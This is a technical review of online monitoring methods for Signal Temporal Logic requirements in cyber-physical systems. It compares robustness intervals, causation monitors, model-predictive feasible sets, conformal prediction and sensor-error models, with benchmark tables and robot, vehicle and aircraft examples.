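In the introduction to both versions of the paper, Deshmukh and colleagues report savings of 10 to 20 per cent "in a majority of experiments", with an overhead below 1 per cent. In the section on CPSGrader they again claim savings in a majority of experiments, and add that the algorithm was consistently 40 to 80 times faster than the naive monitor. The tables, which are the same in both versions, don't fully support these claims.

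Early stopping saved more than 10 per cent of the time for four of the nine CPSGrader formulas and two of the five diesel settings, fewer than half in each test. Ten per cent better describes the average saving, which was 19 of 167 hours (11 per cent) on the diesel model and 259 of 2,598 minutes (10 per cent) in CPSGrader.

Monitoring took less than 1 per cent of the simulation time for seven of the nine formulas. For keep_bump it took almost 2 per cent, which was still worthwhile because four and a half minutes of monitoring saved 56 minutes of simulation. For what_hill it took about 10 per cent, and 25 minutes of monitoring saved only 6 minutes of simulation. An offline monitor would have been the better choice there, although the table doesn't give its running time. That time is probably small, because even the naive monitor, which repeats the offline computation at every sample, took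 only about 19,000 seconds in total.

The speed-up over the naive monitor was between 45 and 84 times for eight formulas, but only 13 times for what_hill. Deshmukh and colleagues don't print that formula or comment on the result. Their conclusion that the savings far outweigh the overhead still holds for the tests as a whole. Monitoring all nine formulas took 31 minutes, most of it for what_hill.

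### One start time or many

Measurements of a newer program show a much higher overhead for computing the interval. MSTLO, a library by Thomsen and colleagues, can compute the RoSI, or it can wait until the horizon has passed and return the ordinary robustness ("delayed" mode). In a third mode, it returns true or false as soon as the verdict is certain, without a score. The team timed all three modes on a current laptop, using 20,000 samples of an oscillating signal taken once a second. The figures are in microseconds per sample.

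| Formula | Delayed robustness | Early true or false | RoSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0.5 and x > −0.5 | 0.156 | 0.163 | 0.171 |
| always(0, 1000) (if x > 0.5 then eventually(0, 100) x < 0) | 0.287 | 0.268 | 469 |
| (x < 0.5) until(0, 1000) (x < 0) | 4.39 | 1.12 | 2,730 |

In the first row, where the formula has no time windows, computing the interval's two numbers instead of a single score adds almost no time. The interval takes about 1,600 times as long to compute as the delayed score in the second row, and about 600 times as long in the third.

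Thomsen and colleagues explain that Lemire's method helps less when intervals overlap. The monitor can delete an earlier reading of 4 when a higher reading of 6 arrives. But it can't delete an earlier interval of [−2, 4] when [−3, 10] arrives, because the score inside the earlier interval may turn out to be higher.

Keeping separate lists for the two bounds, as Deshmukh and colleagues do, avoids the overlap, but stored bounds can still change. After the second sample of the four-sample example, the lower bounds below "always" are 4, −2 and −10. "Always" takes the minimum, so the list keeps only the −10. Two samples later the −10 has become 5, and the true minimum is the −2 that is no longer in the list. The monitor has to rebuild the list from the queue, and the pseudocode does so by rerunning the sliding maximum at every sample, which takes longer as the queue grows. In the MSTLO tests,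 the time per sample for the RoSI rose in proportion to the window for "always" and to its square for "until". The delayed score took constant time for "always" and rose in proportion to the window for "until".

MSTLO also does more work, because it scores the formula from every time step, whereas Deshmukh and colleagues score each run once, from time 0. The formula in the second row needs 1,100 seconds of data, so at any moment about 1,100 start times have no final score, and each has its own interval. We therefore can't assume that a monitor of this kind would match the overhead of under 1 per cent in most of the earlier tests.

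Breach is built to monitor a formula from a fixed start time. Thomsen and colleagues write that its online module re-evaluates the whole signal so far at every step, which limits it to cases where the time horizon is known in advance. This is hard to reconcile with Deshmukh and colleagues' statement that they implemented the worklist algorithm in Breach, unless the software has changed since. *STLRom*, a later library from Decyphir, the company that Donzé had joined by 2017, also computes the interval from a single start time, which is 0 unless the user picks another. According to its documentation, the algorithm is "not exactly the one described in this paper".

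A monitor that can wait for later data before giving a result avoids most of this computation. The *RTAMT* library (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) does this through pastification. To check that every request gets an answer within 5 seconds, it checks whether there was a request 5 seconds ago and whether an answer has come since, and it returns a single robustness number. In tests by Thomsen and colleagues, RTAMT took 4.76 microseconds per sample on the second formula and 218 on the third, slower than MSTLO's delayed mode but far faster than its RoSI computation.

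Whether the interval can be computed in time depends on the sampling rate. A controller that takes 200 samples per second leaves 5 milliseconds for each, and a window of 1,000 samples then covers 5 seconds. At the speeds in the table, computing the RoSI would take 9 per cent of the 5 milliseconds for the second formula and 55 per cent for the third, but an embedded processor is usually slower than a laptop. At 1,000 samples per second, even the laptop would be too slow for the third formula.

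Someone who only wants to abort failing simulations doesn't need the interval. The early stops in the diesel and CPSGrader tests required only its sign, so a true-or-false monitor like MSTLO's third mode should have stopped the same runs, with about as much computation as the delayed score or less. The extra computation for the interval provides the range of scores still possible before the verdict is settled.

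## Guarding an autonomous system with the interval

An early verdict can trigger a safe reaction on a moving vehicle, as well as save computing time. Deshmukh and colleagues give this use as a motive but tested the method only in simulation. The later STL studies in this section also used simulations. Monitors of a different kind already run on real vehicles. Finkbeiner and colleagues mention autonomous aircraft as one use of stream-based tools such as RTLola, which compute running statistics from sensor data and raise an alarm when a condition is met.

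Runtime assurance protects a system in operation with a monitor and a safe fallback. An untrusted controller, often a neural network, runs the system most of the time. The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers trust, such as one that brakes to a halt. The monitor checks the requirement, and a switching rule determines when the fallback takes over and when it hands control back. The monitor must therefore give a warning while there is still time to act, and later indicate that the danger has passed.

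### A warning threshold on the upper bound

Suppose a robot must stay more than 5 metres from a person for 60 seconds. In STL, this is always(0, 60) (d − 5 > 0), where d is the distance between them in metres. The sensor measures distances from 0 to 100 metres once per second.

| Second | Distance | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | [−5, 7] |
| 1 | 9 | [−5, 4] |
| 2 | 7 | [−5, 2] |
| 3 | 6 | [−5, 1] |
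| 4 | 4 | [−5, −1] |

The lower bound stays at −5 until the last reading, because the distance could still drop to zero, so only the upper bound is useful to the switching rule. If the rule triggers only when the upper bound is negative, the fallback starts at second 4, when the robot is already too close. With a warning threshold of 3, the fallback starts at second 2, at a distance of 7 metres.

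The threshold doesn't work for deciding when to hand control back. If the fallback opens the distance to 20 metres, the upper bound stays at 2 because no later reading can raise it. One solution is to start a second monitor when the fallback takes over, with a requirement that describes recovery, such as eventually(0, 30) always(0, 5) (d − 10 > 0). Its lower bound turns positive once the distance has stayed above 10 metres for five seconds. Another is to restart the original monitor at every sample, but its upper bound is then the current distance minus 5, so a threshold on the sensor reading would give the same result.

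Requirements with a deadline are harder to guard. In the earlier drive, a car that came too close had two seconds to open the gap again. One second after the reading of 9 metres, the upper bound is 3 whether the car is recovering or has stayed at 9 metres. The bound differs only at the deadline, when it is 2 if the car recovered and −1 if it didn't. Until then, the interval allows for even physically impossible recoveries.

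In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out that robustness has no direct physical meaning when a formula combines signals with different units. For "distance above 5 metres or speed below 2 metres per second", the score is the larger of a distance and a speed, so a threshold of 3 has no fixed meaning. They suggest scaling each signal by its known operating range before computing robustness.

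### Violations that the interval hides

An upper bound that never recovers can also hide later events. Zhang, An and colleagues call this masking in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023). In their example, a vehicle must keep its speed below 10 for 100 time units. It breaks the limit at time 20, and by time 30 the upper bound has fallen to −5. The speed drops back below the limit at time 35 and exceeds it again from 40 to 45. The upper bound stays at −5 throughout, so it shows neither the slowdown nor the second violation.

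Masking is harmless when the aim is to abort a failed simulation, but a vehicle on the road keeps going after its first violation. Zhang and colleagues also cite a monitor for SENT, a protocol that carries sensor data in cars, for which engineers need to detect every violation. An earlier remedy restarts the monitor after each violation. In the speed example, the restarted monitor finds both violations, but its interval still only shrinks between restarts, so it doesn't show the speed coming down after time 30.

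Their own remedy is a causation monitor, which computes at each sample how far the current value is from causing a violation. For a plain "always", this causation distance is the margin of the current sample. In the robot example, it goes through 7, 4, 2, 1 and −1, then rises to 15 when the fallback has increased the physical distance to 20 metres. A switching rule could start the fallback when the causation distance drops below 3 and end it when the causation distance rises above 10.

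For "eventually", a sample can cause a violation only if the whole window has failed. The monitor therefore takes the larger of the sample's own causation distance and the interval's upper bound for the "eventually" formula. This requires the original interval rules plus a second calculation.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the new values are enough to rebuild the original interval, so switching to the causation monitor loses no information. The interval's upper bound is the lowest causation distance so far. In the robot example, the causation distances are 7, 4, 2, 1, −1, 15, and their running minimum is 7, 4, 2, 1, −1, −1, which is the upper bound. The lower bound is the highest value so far of a matching distance for satisfaction.

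Deshmukh and colleagues built the monitor on top of Breach and tested it on two simulated car systems, a fuel controller from Toyota and an automatic transmission. They checked each requirement on ten randomly generated runs. In one of the fuel runs, the air-to-fuel ratio broke its limit five times, and the interval showed only the first. The table gives average monitoring times in milliseconds per run.

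| Requirement | Interval | With restarts | Causation, yes or no | Causation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel: deviation always below 0.1 | 14.6 | 8.8 | 36.9 | 15.1 |
| Fuel: deviation below 0.08 at least once in every 1.5 s | 26.8 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 27.4 |
| Fuel: deviation above 0.08 ends within 2 s | 42.0 | 45.5 | 48.4 | 81.0 |
| Transmission: at speeds above 50, engine below 3,000 rpm at some point 1 to 3 s later | 16.7 | 24.0 | 96.1 | 31.2 |

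The causation distance took at most about twice as long to compute as the interval. Simulation and monitoring together took about one second per run, and computing the causation distance accounted for between 1.5 and 8 per cent of that time. The yes-or-no version was often slower, because it collects every past sample that contributed to the violation.

Unlike the interval, the causation distance can recover, but it gives no earlier warning of a missed deadline. For the car that stays at 9 metres, the causation distance and the upper bound are both 3 at second 3 and −1 at second 4. An earlier warning requires some knowledge of what the car can do next.

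### Ruling out what physics forbids

Suppose the robot is 12 metres from the person, is approaching at 6 metres per second and can slow down by at most 2 metres per second every second. It needs 9 metres to stop, so it will come within 3 metres of the person whatever its controller does. The upper bound is still 7, because the interval includes completions in which the robot stops instantly.

Yu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, exclude such completions with a model of the form xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), where x is the state of the system and u is the control input. For every time step they compute a feasible set, which contains the states from which some sequence of inputs can still meet the rest of the requirement. They start at the last step and work backwards:

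- during an "always x in H", a state is feasible if it lies in H and some input leads to a feasible state at the next step;
- during an "eventually x in H", a state is feasible if it lies in H and the system can still meet all later parts of the requirement, or if some input leads to a feasible state at the next step.

At the last step of an "eventually", only the first of its two options remains. All of this happens before the run. During the run, the monitor only has to check whether the current state is in the stored set and remember whether the current "eventually" has already been met.

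One of their examples is the system xₖ₊₁ = 0.2xₖ² + 0.16xₖ + uₖ, with inputs between −1 and 1. Among other things, x must stay between 0 and 1 from step 12 to step 15. Even with the lowest input, a state above about 2.79 at step 11 leads to a value above 1 at step 12. The test run exceeded that threshold, so the monitor reported the violation at step 11, before the window opened. The original interval would have been inconclusive at that point. In a second example, a robot had to be in an assembly area from step 8 to step 10, and the monitor raised the alarm at step 7 because the robot was too far away.

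With an exact model and exact feasible sets, the monitor reports a violation if and only if no sequence of inputs can still meet the requirement. The sets often have to be approximated, however, and the monitor misses violations if they are too large or raises false alarms if they are too small. Yu and colleagues recommend the smaller sets for safety-critical systems. Their method doesn't allow one time operator inside another, and the time windows of different operators can't overlap, although overlapping "always" windows can be rewritten.

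*Model predictive online monitoring of dynamical systems for nested signal temporal logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2026) allows nested operators. The monitor records whether each predicate was true at each past time step, and the feasible set depends on this record as well as on the time. In one test, a heated room had to be between 20 and 25 degrees at least once in every five-minute window, written always(0, 10) eventually(0, 5) (20 ≤ x ≤ 25). If the room was last in that range at minute 9, it has until minute 15 to return. Under the paper's heating equation, it can do so only if its temperature at minute 13 is between about 16 and 28 degrees. Two test runs were identical up to that point, and the monitor rejected one of them at minute 13.

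Han and colleagues prove that the monitor produces no false alarms and no missed alarms if the model and the feasible sets are exact. For nonlinear systems, they approximate the sets on a grid. The work before the run can be enormous, because the number of possible records can double for each predicate at each time step. One predicate over 15 steps allows about 33,000 records, and two predicates allow about a billion. The check during the run takes constant time. The monitor gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and the team leaves a version with robustness scores to future work.

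An exact alarm comes too late to trigger a switch to the fallback controller, because by then no controller can meet the requirement. The fallback has to take over while the state is still feasible, for instance when the untrusted controller's next command would take the system out of the feasible set. This is another reason to prefer sets that are too small, since the alarm then comes while it may still be possible to meet the requirement. A state inside the set does not guarantee success, because the controller may not choose the inputs that would work. Neither team tested its monitor with a fallback controller.

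### Forecasts with a known error rate

Many systems have no exact model, but engineers may have recordings of earlier runs. Deshmukh objected to predictors in 2015 but later helped develop a method that uses them and measures their error. The method, described in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022), trains a neural network to forecast the rest of a run. It then uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to turn the forecast errors on earlier runs into a bound on the error for the next run.

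They set aside some recorded runs for calibration. For each run, they subtract the actual robustness from the forecast robustness, so a positive difference means the forecast was too optimistic. For K runs and an error rate δ, they sort the differences from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the margin C. With 200 runs and a 5 per cent error rate, C is the 191st smallest difference. The actual robustness of a new run is then at least its forecast robustness minus C, with probability at least 95 per cent. The monitor clears a run if its forecast robustness is greater than C.

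This "direct" method bounds the error of the final score. Their "indirect" method bounds the error of each forecast state and then computes the worst score that these bounds allow. This worst score resembles the lower bound of the original interval, except that a missing sample can lie only near its forecast instead of anywhere in the sensor's range. The indirect method also shows which part of the requirement is at risk, but it has to divide the error rate among all the forecast steps. With 200 steps and an overall rate of 5 per cent, it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs to give a finite bound, while the direct method needs 19.

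The guarantee holds regardless of how the system works or how good the forecasts are, although poor forecasts produce a large C. It requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs and to be independent of them. This may no longer be true once a fallback has intervened. A follow-up, *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), addresses changes in the distribution.

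The 95 per cent is also an average over all runs and calibration sets. At most 5 per cent of all runs are both cleared and in violation, but the share of violations among cleared runs can be higher. If the monitor clears only a tenth of all runs, up to half of those could be violations without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee applies to a single check, made at a time fixed in advance, so a monitor that repeats the check at every sample has more chances to be wrong.

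Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds, and on two learned controllers that steered a simulated car through a long bend. One controller imitated an expert driver, and the other used a safety function learned from expert driving. The car had to stay within 2.25 of the lane centre. A second requirement was to correct any deviation above 1.25 within 5 seconds and hold the correction for another 5 seconds. Each row of the table covers 100 test runs with the direct method and a 5 per cent error rate.

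| Test | Score within the bound | Cleared but in violation |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, lane limit | 95 | 1 |
| Imitation controller, correction | 98 | 1 |
| Safety-function controller, lane limit | 95 | 0 |
| Safety-function controller, correction | 92 | 2 |

The 92 is below the target of 95, but chance could explain a gap of that size in 100 runs. Little can be learned about false alarms from these counts, since a monitor that never cleared any run would score perfectly in the last column. The indirect method also cleared no violating F-16 run, but its scores were more pessimistic. The team didn't try it on the car, because 200 calibration runs were too few.

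### When the readings are wrong

The original interval treats every past sample as exact. If the robot's distance sensor can be wrong by 1.5 metres, the reading of 4 metres could come from a true distance of 5.5 metres, and the upper bound of −1 no longer proves a violation. Widening each past sample to a range, as Baird and colleagues do, raises the upper bound to 0.5, so the monitor cannot yet give a verdict.

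Widening also brings back the dependency problem of interval arithmetic, which ignores that errors in different readings can cancel out. Finkbeiner and colleagues follow an ISO standard and split the error into a fixed but unknown offset for each sensor and a random part that changes with every measurement. In their example, a warehouse robot works out its position by adding up measured distances, each of which can be off by up to 0.9 from the offset and up to 0.1 from the random part. If the robot moves along a rail and back again, the offset cancels out and the position is uncertain by only 0.2, compared with 2.0 under plain interval arithmetic.

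Their online monitor raises an alarm when more than 65 per cent of the range of possible positions is outside the permitted area. This avoids endless "undecided" verdicts, but an alarm no longer proves a violation. The monitor also checks each moment separately to keep its memory use constant, so it can miss violations that show up only when several readings are compared.

They give an example in which no single moment raises an alarm. Their offline analysis shows that no single true path fits all the readings and stays inside the area. One reading could be harmless only if the offset were positive, and a later reading rules that out. A robot can't rely on this analysis during operation because the analysis needs the complete recording. Their tool uses its own specification language, but they cite earlier work that applies the same error model to STL.

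All of these methods need a maximum error. A manufacturer can state one for a distance sensor, but it is much harder to state one for a neural network that estimates distances from camera images. If the network overlooks the person at second 4 and returns 100 metres instead of 4, the upper bound stays at 1 and the monitor misses the violation. Covering this mistake would require an error margin of 96 metres, and hardly any reading could then settle the verdict.
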